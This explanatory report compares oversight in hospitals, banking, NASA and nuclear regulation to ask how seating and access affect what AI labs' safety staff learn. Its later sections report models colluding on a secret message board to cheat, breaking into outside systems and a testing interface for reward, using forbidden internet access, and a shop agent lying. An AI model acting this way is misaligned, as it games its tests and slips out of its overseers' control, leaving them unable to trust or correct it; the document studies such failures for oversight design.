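*The roles and patterns of critical care pharmacists*, a 2024 review, argues that pharmacists have to attend rounds to get full information about a patient's treatment and understand its goals. The right dose can depend on those goals, so a pharmacist who sees only the order may mistake an unusual dose for an error or not know to question an ordinary dose that is wrong for the patient.

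The Boston doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about drug orders. The advice may have been good, but the pharmacist may also have held back recommendations the doctors were likely to refuse. Changing a dose takes a doctor little effort, whereas an AI safety team's objection could delay a launch by a month, so a lab would probably accept far fewer than 99% of its safety team's recommendations.

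The pharmacist could attend the unit's rounds without having a desk there. A lab could similarly try sending a safety specialist to the meetings where researchers plan training runs, wherever the specialist sits the rest of the day.

### Bank supervisors with farther to drive

Bank supervisors check whether a bank could survive losses on its loans. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what happened after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place, all of which raised their risk of failure.

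Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) report in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* that the effects of closing an office were stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. A change of staff alone wouldn't produce that pattern, though experienced supervisors may also leave when an office closes, and their replacements may not know the banks. Gopalan and his colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of collecting soft information from a distance. Such information doesn't fit easily into a form, such as an impression that a manager is evasive about certain loans.

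*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, found that banks that had lost their local regulatory office had larger loan losses and failed more often during the 2008–09 financial crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner, restricted large cash payouts, and given advice that improved banks' returns for the risk they took.

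These studies come closer than any office study to showing that distance from a checker leads to disasters. They don't show that missing information was the cause, because a bank that expects fewer visits may take more risks even if its supervisors know as much as before. Researchers at an AI lab probably have less to gain from a safety team's absence than a bank's owners have to gain from a supervisor's absence. The distances in these studies are also much longer than those between teams in the same building.

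### One launch decision at three sites

The engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch in January 1986 were in Utah. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, and they feared that cold weather would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the boosters' segments. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members.

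The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision from archives. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes a two-hour teleconference on the eve of the launch among 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama challenged the engineers' analysis, and the Thiokol group in Utah went off the line to discuss it. Four Thiokol managers then overruled the engineers' advice against launching and announced that the company recommended going ahead.

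The Marshall managers asked if anyone had more to say. Nobody spoke, so people at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that, during the break, the top decision-maker at Marshall had been listing the people to call to stop the launch.

Vaughan calls this kind of failure structural secrecy, in which the division of work among groups and sites keeps danger signs from the people who need them, although nobody means to hide anything. Psych Safety points out in a guide to research on speaking up that the Thiokol engineers did raise their concerns. The problem was that the relevant information never came together in one place.

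Sharing a room with the managers who overruled them didn't help the engineers speak up, though if everyone had been in one room, somebody might have noticed the engineers' expressions or asked them directly. Some people at the other sites had useful information but kept quiet because of their rank and the rules about who could speak.

The warning was also hard to act on. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and the charts contradicted each other. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, but their charts included data indicating that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and other data showing problems on the warmest launch, at 75°F. NASA expected engineers to support their recommendations with numbers, and by that standard the argument was weak. Vaughan thinks the outcome might have been different if everyone had discussed what they knew cooperatively instead of contesting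 the engineers' proof.

### The case for keeping a distance

The years before the launch support the opposite worry, that people who work together come to accept the same dangers. The engineers who protested that night had recommended earlier launches despite damage to the O-rings. The damage surprised them when it first appeared, but they concluded from their analysis that a second O-ring would hold if one failed, so they judged the risk acceptable. They based their next judgement on that one. By mid-1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight, and the group took this as a sign that it understood the problem. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

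A safety specialist who joined such a group would probably come to see the damage as its members did. Knowing what researchers consider normal helps a specialist understand their remarks, but it also makes the specialist less likely to be alarmed. If everyone nearby treats a model's cheating in training as a routine nuisance, the specialist may soon do the same.

The specialist also comes to depend on researchers' goodwill. Researchers do not have to mention odd results over coffee, and they may stop if the last one they mentioned led to a three-week delay. A specialist who wants to keep hearing about such results has a reason to let small problems go, and doing so will seem sensible each time. Friendship adds to the pressure, since it is hard to oppose a launch that the people at the next desk have spent a year preparing for.

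The harm is also hard to detect, because a specialist who has come to share the researchers' assumptions will report in good faith that all is well. Executives will trust that report more because it comes from someone who works beside the researchers, whereas they know that a distant safety team may be missing things. If this happens often, a lab would be better off with a safety team that hears less but objects freely.

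Economists call it capture when people who are supposed to check an organisation begin to serve its interests. Gopalan and colleagues name capture as the main risk of local supervision. But banks became riskier when local supervisors disappeared, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh the conflicts of interest. That is true on average, and a few banks could still have had badly compromised supervisors.

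The Challenger case is also weaker evidence for seating safety teams apart than it first appears. Engineers in Utah and managers in Alabama were among those who came to accept O-ring damage. They worked 1,000 miles or more apart but shared data, deadlines, assumptions and a way of judging risk. A safety team on another floor could come to accept risks in the same way if it reads the same reports and works to the same launch schedule as the research team.

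### Inspectors based at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to keep its inspectors close to the plants but not too friendly with the people who run them. In 1977 its staff compared five arrangements, from inspectors who travelled from regional offices to an inspector in every control room around the clock. They recommended full-time inspectors on site. According to Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997), the NRC posted the first 20 of these resident inspectors in 1978. The agency wanted to know more about conditions at the plants, check the operators' performance for itself and respond faster to incidents.

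The NRC now stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They visit the control room, read logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns, according to the agency's *Resident Inspector Program*. Employees can also bring allegations to them.

During the pandemic, NRC inspectors had to telework from 20 March to 28 May 2020, and resident inspectors went to their plants less often. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC’s Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) found that inspectors still completed nearly all of the year's required procedures, and that operators gave them better access to plant data than before. But the NRC had not worked out whether remote inspection affected the results. Some people feared that inspectors would miss chance observations and conversations about emerging problems. The number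 of completed procedures can't show whether they did, because it covers only what inspectors had planned to look at.

Congress worried early on that daily contact with plant staff would make inspectors lose their objectivity. In response, the NRC had by 1980 chosen experienced people, tightened its code of conduct, kept resident inspectors in frequent touch with regional supervisors and limited each posting to three years. It also wanted at least two inspectors at every operating site, but at first it couldn't afford them.

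The limit on postings has changed repeatedly. In 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that mandatory moves would drive away experienced inspectors. It also said that an inspector typically took one to two years to get to know a plant, the estimate used in the last column of the table.

| From | Longest posting | Main reason for the change | Share of a full posting spent getting to know the plant |
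|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 or earlier | 3 years | Objectivity | 33–67% |
| 1981 | 5 years | Recruitment and retention | 20–40% |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's objection | Varies |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look | 20–40% |
| 1997 | 7 years | Relocation costs | 14–29% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts | 10–20% |

The NRC has twice raised its limit on how long inspectors can stay at one plant since 1988, but neither increase was based on evidence that inspectors stay objective for longer. The latest was meant to address "continued difficulty in staffing" (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's staff did conclude that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The Inspector General's office had criticised the agency for issuing inconsistent guidance on the seven-year limit, saying this could create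 the appearance of a conflict of interest.

A long limit on postings doesn't guarantee that inspectors know their plant well. In November 1997, resident inspectors below senior rank had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years, and GAO estimated that many were still learning it. Callan reports that 22.3% of resident inspectors left the programme that year, twice the share of three years earlier. Callan also thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurement of objectivity.

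The NRC's current *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, revised in March 2025, defines objectivity as freedom from partiality and antagonism. Resident inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Their managers should speak to them several times a week, watch them at work at least once a year where practical, and check whether they verify what plant staff tell them. Separate rules discourage inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees.

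One of these safeguards could work against the others. Senior NRC managers are supposed to ask plant managers what they think of the agency's work there. This may expose a needlessly hostile inspector, but it also gives inspectors a reason to stay on good terms with the people they inspect.

The NRC now rates itself on whether its resident inspectors get experience at other sites. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that this measure was red, the worst rating, in 2025 and attributes this to the government shutdown late that year. Because the measure tracks visits to other plants, even a good rating would not show that inspectors had remained objective at their own.

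### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw

In March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had been leaking through cracked tubes and eating into the lid for at least four years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water at that spot, and it was bulging and had begun to crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

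The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and they knew about the warning signs. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) lists several:

- After repairs in 1999, unexplained leakage was still about two and a half to four times its old level, though well below the legal limit.
- Workers cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
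- Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.
- The filters also collected rust particles.

The inspectors didn't know that these signs could mean a corroding lid. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of them a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant and would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company didn't clean the lid before the restart, although its records indicated that it had.

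The inspectors weren't alarmed by the signs, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues elsewhere in the NRC, some of whom might have recognised the danger. The regional inspector who oversaw the plant's refuelling shutdown in 2000 was in turn unaware of the NRC's own bulletins and letters about boric acid corrosion. This is another example of structural secrecy, this time within the regulator, where different people held the evidence and the knowledge of what it might mean.

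An AI lab that seats one safety specialist among its researchers could have the same gap. The specialist might hear about a strange training result but not recognise it, while a colleague two floors away who would have recognised it might never hear about it.

There are some signs of regulatory capture in this failure. The NRC regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In its 1999 inspection reports, the NRC described the rust and related problems as a "distraction to plant personnel", a phrase the plant's own managers might have used. But ignorance and overwork explain much of the failure without any misplaced loyalty. Plants typically produced several hundred problem reports a month, and the NRC had unfilled inspector posts.

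The evidence of capture is stronger for a decision the agency made in late 2001. After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. It drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's Inspector General later said that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for the owner's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the Inspector General's report. GAO separately found that the agency's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

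If the Inspector General was right, the NRC put the company's interests first in a negotiation that didn't depend on anyone sharing a building. The NRC was legally independent and could shut down the plant, but that wasn't enough to prevent this once its staff had begun to weigh the owner's costs.

### Close to the work but answerable to someone else

The resident inspectors show that people can work close to those they check while their authority comes from elsewhere. They work at the plant, but the NRC employs them and decides where they go next. They collect information and raise problems, and the agency decides on enforcement. An AI lab could divide the work similarly, with some safety staff sitting among the researchers and someone outside the research team deciding whether to block a launch. Independence inside one company has limits, however, because every reporting line leads to the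 same executives, whether or not safety and research are merged, as they now are at OpenAI.

This division of work protects the decision from friendships at the plant, but information must pass through more people, and at Davis-Besse it didn't get through. Even with a separate reporting line, a supervisor could deliberately block a warning. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that an NRC supervisor had suppressed violations that inspectors found at nuclear plants. It didn't substantiate the complaint, and it found that the supervisor had sometimes come to agree with an inspector. Inspectors still need another way to raise a warning, and the NRC has procedures for staff who disagree with their managers.

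Rules about what to report can also block information. The NRC tells its inspectors not to track minor issues or look for trends in them, and it strengthened this instruction in 2005, three years after the discovery at Davis-Besse. The rule may keep inspectors focused on serious hazards, but the leak at Davis-Besse stayed below the limit for years, and the trend should have stood out. The researcher's note about edited tests is a similarly minor issue, and a safety specialist under such a rule might hear about three similar episodes and report none.

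Changes the NRC has made or proposed since 2025, including those it adopted in March 2026, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC kept the requirement for two resident inspectors at each plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, their presence should reduce the number of visits by regional teams, whose inspections tend to be broader. Treating residents as a substitute for these teams is risky, because outside visitors may be the most likely to notice what residents have stopped seeing.

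Authority may also affect what people are willing to say. An employee who wants a hazard fixed has good reason to tell an inspector whose agency can shut the plant down. But a researcher who only wants to complain about a wasted afternoon might prefer to tell someone with no power over the launch. The Boston doctors could likewise discuss a prescription with a pharmacist who could advise but not overrule them. None of these studies compares what people tell a colleague who can stop their work with what they tell one who can't.

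## What is known about where AI labs' safety staff work and what they can see

It is much harder to find out where an AI lab seats its safety staff than how many inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at a nuclear plant, which anyone can look up. The idea that safety staff usually sit apart from researchers is therefore an assumption. Reporters have described parts of Anthropic's offices and OpenAI's rules on who may discuss what, but mostly while covering other questions.

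### Desks and floors at Anthropic

In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) profiled Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how the company's models affect people and society. The team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Miles McCain, a research engineer on the team, said it sat only a couple of rows of desks from the trust and safety staff and had a good working relationship with them as a result. The two groups also had a Slack channel for passing on concerns.

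McCain's remark is rare first-hand testimony that seating affects contact inside an AI lab. It fits the Allen curve, because two rows of desks is well within the range where contact falls steeply with distance, and the evidence that people who sit close together also write to each other more. But both groups McCain mentions do safety work, so the remark doesn't show how far either sits from the people who train the models.

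In late 2024 the societal impacts team built and ran tests of how people might misuse Claude, Anthropic's model, around elections, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities. This shared work would have given the two teams reason to talk wherever they sat.

In another joint project, two members of Anthropic's societal impacts team worked with its safeguards team to search for misuse with Clio, a tool that groups users' conversations by topic. They found a network of bots producing spam that the company's safety classifiers had missed, and Anthropic then stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse. This was a planned search, so the discovery didn't depend on anyone hearing about the bots by chance.

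The team was less well connected to the top of the company. Its head, Deep Ganguli, met the chief science officer every month but didn't talk regularly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest that the team study AI's effects on the economy, not realising that it was already discussing how to do so. Field links this to the team's freedom to choose its own projects, which meant that others didn't always know what it was doing, and doesn't mention distance as a cause.

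A team of nine also can't know everyone in a company of 2,000. If each member regularly talked to 20 colleagues outside the team, with no overlap, together they would reach 180 people, or 9% of the company. Anyone else who saw something odd would have to know that the team might be interested, or mention it to someone who did. Alex Tamkin, one of the two who found the bots, told Field that coordination takes more effort in a company ten times the size it was two years before. Tamkin later transferred to the alignment team, the kind of move Allen thought was the most effective way to spread knowledge.

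Anthropic's press staff refused to show Field the team's workspace, or even a photograph of it with the screens blacked out. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* (New Yorker, February 2026) that outsiders can't enter eight of the ten floors the company occupies in San Francisco, and that access to the inner workings of its models is even more restricted. This secrecy protects Anthropic from spies, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check who sits near whom.

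These floors are closed to visitors, but safety staff may still be allowed on them. Lewis-Kraus doesn't specify which employees have access to the models. Anthropic has sometimes shared more with its own staff than with the public, such as when it let an internal testing team read the redacted parts of a risk report.

Some separation is probably unavoidable given the number of floors. If Anthropic spread its staff evenly and at random over ten floors, any two people would have a one-in-ten chance of working on the same floor. But companies don't seat people at random, and Anthropic may well put its alignment researchers beside the people who train Claude.

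Staff may also hear about the model's behaviour through casual conversation. Lewis-Kraus found that everyone at Anthropic gossiped about Claude. A version of Claude ran a small shop from a fridge in the lunchroom, where it gave away discounts, asked customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and falsely insisted that it had visited a supplier. People from different teams who talk about the shop over lunch could easily go on to mention what they have seen at work. But only a few people may know that an unreleased model has started cheating in training, whereas any employee could see the shop's mistakes.

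OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may not seat their staff as Anthropic does. Reports about OpenAI describe a restriction that could matter more than seating.

### Inside or outside the tent

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. Three summaries of the report, including SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), describe a system called tenting, in which employees need clearance for each sensitive project. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only cleared staff could discuss the o1 model in shared parts of the office while OpenAI was developing it in 2024. The company also put fingerprint scanners on some office areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

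McKay writes that the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected of copying its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI said it was investing in security generally, not responding to any one incident. Neither explanation is about withholding information from safety staff, although tenting could have that effect.

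The early rules were strict. One of the newspaper's sources recalled that "you either had everything or nothing". It isn't clear whether this person worked on safety, or even at OpenAI. The same source said the company later relaxed the system, so that more people got access to what they needed without getting access to everything else.

SiliconANGLE, McKay and The Decoder don't mention whether safety staff were inside the tents. OpenAI tests its models before release, so some safety staff presumably got clearance for o1 eventually. The timing matters because a tester who joins a project a month before launch has missed the earlier training runs and may not know which of them to ask about.

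Sitting near the researchers would be of little use to anyone without clearance. A researcher couldn't tell them about an odd training run, and a tester who overheard would learn something they weren't supposed to know. The illustrative formula for the Allen curve gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If ten testers with clearance sit 15 metres from a researcher, the chance that the researcher talks to at least one of them in a given week is 64%. If only three have clearance, the chance that the researcher talks to one who can discuss the project is 26%. If all ten have clearance but sit 50 metres away, it is 40%. On these assumptions, clearing the whole team would raise the chance more than moving a partly cleared team closer.

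Another difficulty with clearing only one or two specialists is that they may see a strange result without recognising it, and they can't describe it to an uncleared colleague who would. Because tenting deliberately restricts who can share information, it can leave some people with the evidence and others with the knowledge of what it might mean, as happened by accident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

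The looser version of the system isn't clearly better for a safety team, because under the stricter rule a cleared tester got everything. Under the looser one, people receive only what they need, so somebody must decide in advance what safety staff need. That person would probably include test results and launch dates, but would be unlikely to include a note about a bug that one researcher has already fixed.

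After its models broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI said it would isolate its test environments more strictly and tighten control over access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These measures are meant to contain and secure the models, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they will change what its safety staff can see.

### Teams merged and split at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams many times. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists three that the company closed: Superalignment, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024; AGI Readiness in October 2024; and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team in July 2026 would be a fourth closure.

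Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work). Goldman (2024) published the estimate that August in *Exodus at OpenAI*. If each of the 30 had known the same number of people in research, the departures would have removed about 47% of the links between the two groups, and changing the seating could not restore them.

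The estimate comes from a critic who had already left OpenAI, and the company employed other people to work on the safety of its current products. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams and continued similar work. Those transfers could have created new links, depending on which teams they joined.

The July 2026 merger at OpenAI was meant to improve coordination. Wired's Maxwell Zeff reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Chen wrote in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have "an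 earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen, the head of research at a leading lab, was unusually direct in acknowledging that safety and research were getting harder to coordinate. Chen blamed the pace of work and changed the reporting lines. Zeff doesn't report that anyone moved desks.

The merger could still increase contact, since Allen found that people communicate more within departments than between them. But in Allen's sketch that benefit shrinks as the department grows, so putting two large groups under one executive may add little contact by itself.

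The Next Web cites unnamed critics of the merger who argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. This is compatible with Chen's reasoning, which is mainly about involving safety staff sooner. Safety staff could hear about a problem earlier and still be less able to stop a launch.

The Preparedness dispute raises a similar trade-off. A central risk team keeps an overall view of the risks, but The Next Web points out that it can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on.

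Frequent reorganisation may do harm whichever structure is better. The Financial Times reported that the repeated changes had frustrated OpenAI's staff, according to The Next Web. The company's head of safety systems left at the time of the merger, and the head of Preparedness moved to other work after about five months in the job. A researcher used to telling a particular person about odd results might no longer know whom to tell. If that person was also one of Allen's gatekeepers, losing them could do more harm than the organisation chart suggests.

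### A warning that did not reach the right people

Early reports suggested that nobody at OpenAI noticed its models' behaviour in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff "didn't notice for weeks" that models under test had set up a secret message board to help each other cheat. If those reports were complete, where staff sat would have made no difference.

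OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that an internal team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In the table, the 27 June entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
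|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent (a model acting on its own) using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Security staff investigated an outage and found that agents had compromised a software service | They rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and testing resumed |
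| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. It doesn't say which team saw the board in May, what that team thought of it, or whom it told. The team might have been a research team that considered the board a nuisance, or a safety team that reported a concern and got no answer. Only the first case resembles the problem of the researcher's unread note.

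OpenAI is still reviewing why the warning was missed and hasn't blamed distance, secrecy or haste. It also doesn't mention in its published accounts where any of these people worked. The case therefore shows that important information can stay with one team for weeks inside an AI lab, but it doesn't show that seating contributed.

The response to the June alert is harder to explain by a lack of contact between teams. Responders had already traced the activity to the message board, yet eight days later the leaders of the incident response didn't know about it. The on-call staff also had enough information to consider stopping the test, but decided not to because they didn't think the warning was serious enough.

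OpenAI's Hugging Face Incident Technical Report offers a partial explanation. Behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves). A security engineer might reasonably see a compromised server, while an alignment researcher would see models co-operating against their instructions. Seating an alignment researcher near the engineer might have helped on 27 June, as might requiring the engineer to call one.

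OpenAI is writing a protocol that sets out which behaviours staff must report, which teams must take part in the response and who may stop a test. It is also expanding its use of programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

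OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved the monitors during its later investigation using what it had learned from the incident. Even if the estimate is right, the internal team could have given much earlier warning by reporting what it noticed in May, which no alarm was yet set up to detect. The team did not share what it noticed, whereas an alarm would have been much more likely to alert others.

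The investigation also found a case similar to the invented example of the edited tests. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and the code used to evaluate them. One agent broke into its testing interface, copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. OpenAI discovered the rise in such cheating when it later reviewed its records. Until then, it had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used coding agents, rather than in research. Staff may not have noticed the trend at the time, in which case there would have been no note about it for a safety team to miss.

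Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the company discovered the breakouts. The merger became public in July, after the May observation and the June alert, so the reorganisation is unlikely to explain why those two signals had no effect unless it began much earlier.

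A better-known complaint about late notice at OpenAI concerns its board. Helen Toner, a former director who helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, said that Altman hadn't told the board about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Fortune (2024). Her complaint was that Altman had not been open with the directors, who oversee the company and don't test its models. This therefore isn't a case of safety staff learning late, and sitting closer to the engineers would not obviously have helped.

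### Complaints about speed

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company in an essay in The Atlantic, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson thought his colleagues were able and well-meaning, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and carefully and have layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster.

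OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So at least some safety results were reaching the people who decide on launches and changing their decisions.

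Robinson and Chen drew different conclusions from the company's speed, but both saw it as a problem for safety work. Speed would be a problem even if nobody moved desks. In the earlier made-up case of five conversations a week, bringing the launch forward from four weeks away to two cuts the chance that the news arrives in time from 88% to 65%. Halving the number of conversations per week while keeping the four weeks would have the same effect. A lab that halves its release cycle would therefore need twice as much contact between the teams to keep the chance the same.

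## How far the findings carry over to AI labs

Seating can affect safety only if distance reduces contact and the lost contact affects what people discuss, understand and do. Some of these links are probably about as strong in AI labs as in the workplaces researchers have studied. Others may be weaker, mainly because AI labs write so much down and now have AI do so much of the work.

### Contact at a company that runs on chat

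The simplest reason to doubt that Allen's findings still apply is that people can read a chat channel as easily from another floor as from the next desk. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025 after about a year, wrote that everything there ran on the chat program Slack. According to Gizmodo, he received about ten e-mails while he worked there.

But some people in the later studies had such channels too. The retailer's engineers used Slack and still gave each other less feedback when they sat apart, and the weak ties lost at MIT were e-mail ties. Chat doesn't seem to have kept everyone at OpenAI informed either. The company grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while French-Owen was there, and TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* relays his view that such growth breaks communication and reporting. This is one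 engineer's account, and OpenAI has reorganised several times since.

Chat hasn't replaced meetings at Anthropic. The company's study of its own workforce found that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and that the rise is 16% among technical staff who manage nobody (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). A scheduled meeting can include people from any floor, but the organiser has to know whom to invite.

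The same study found that people who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change department in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Anyone who moves between research and safety could help link the two teams, wherever the teams sit.

### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Claude had become the first place people took questions they used to ask each other. One employee took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. About half of those interviewed said they worked with their team much as before, but others said they dealt with colleagues less. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but admitted that they now got better answers.

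The 80–90% figure doesn't show how many questions colleagues still hear, because the same employee was asking far more questions than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week. If they now ask 20 and take 85% of them to Claude, colleagues hear 3. If they ask 60 at the same rate, colleagues hear 9, almost as many as before.

A broader survey suggests the decline is real. BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 American desk workers, and 49% said teammates came to them less often because they asked AI first, according to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026). For 37%, AI had replaced a teammate in routine conversations or check-ins. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Anthropic's wasn't anonymous. Anthropic's survey also predates much more capable models, so its staff may ask each other even less now.

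If neighbours ask Claude the quick questions they once asked each other, sitting close together produces less contact than it did in Allen's laboratories, and moving them apart reduces contact less. That weakens the case for seating the teams together. But the safety team could hear less than before even if nobody changes desks, because small questions often lead to other news. A tester who walks over to ask how to read a training log might also hear about the model that edited its tests. Claude would explain the log but would have no particular reason to mention that incident.

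Safety staff can also use Claude to find information themselves. Anthropic's security team used the company's coding tool mainly to understand code (48.9% of the team's sessions), specifically the security implications of different parts of the codebase. A safety tester could trace how a training environment lets a model reach its test files without having to ask the environment's builder, but only if the tester already suspected a problem.

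### What people say but don't write down

French-Owen, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that a large training run brings "weird edge cases and things you didn't expect". Most of these are presumably harmless, and researchers don't have time to write a full account of each. The written record will usually include the fix and perhaps a line in a chat channel, but it is less likely to include a researcher's half-formed suspicion that the model's behavior was deliberate. Suspicions are easier to say aloud than to write down, because they may be wrong and a written one stays searchable under the writer's name.

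Anthropic is trying to get more of its work into writing. Its workforce study describes work done in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Beyond Anthropic, *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that staff increasingly feel pushed to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. If a researcher mentions an odd run in an open channel instead of a private message, a safety team could find it wherever the team sits.

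But people may also say less when they know there will be a record. Bernstein and Turban thought that staff in the open offices they studied talked less partly because everyone could see them, and a searchable channel might likewise discourage people from voicing doubts about a colleague's project. No published study seems to have measured whether keeping more records leaves a lab's staff better informed.

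Secrecy makes the written record less useful to a safety team. A lab has good reasons to limit who can read about its most advanced model, which may also be the model that most needs outside scrutiny. If the restriction covers only files, sitting nearby becomes more valuable, because a researcher can still tell a tester over lunch that a certain run deserves a look. If it also covers conversation, as OpenAI's tenting did for one model, sitting nearby doesn't help.

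### A calculation for two teams

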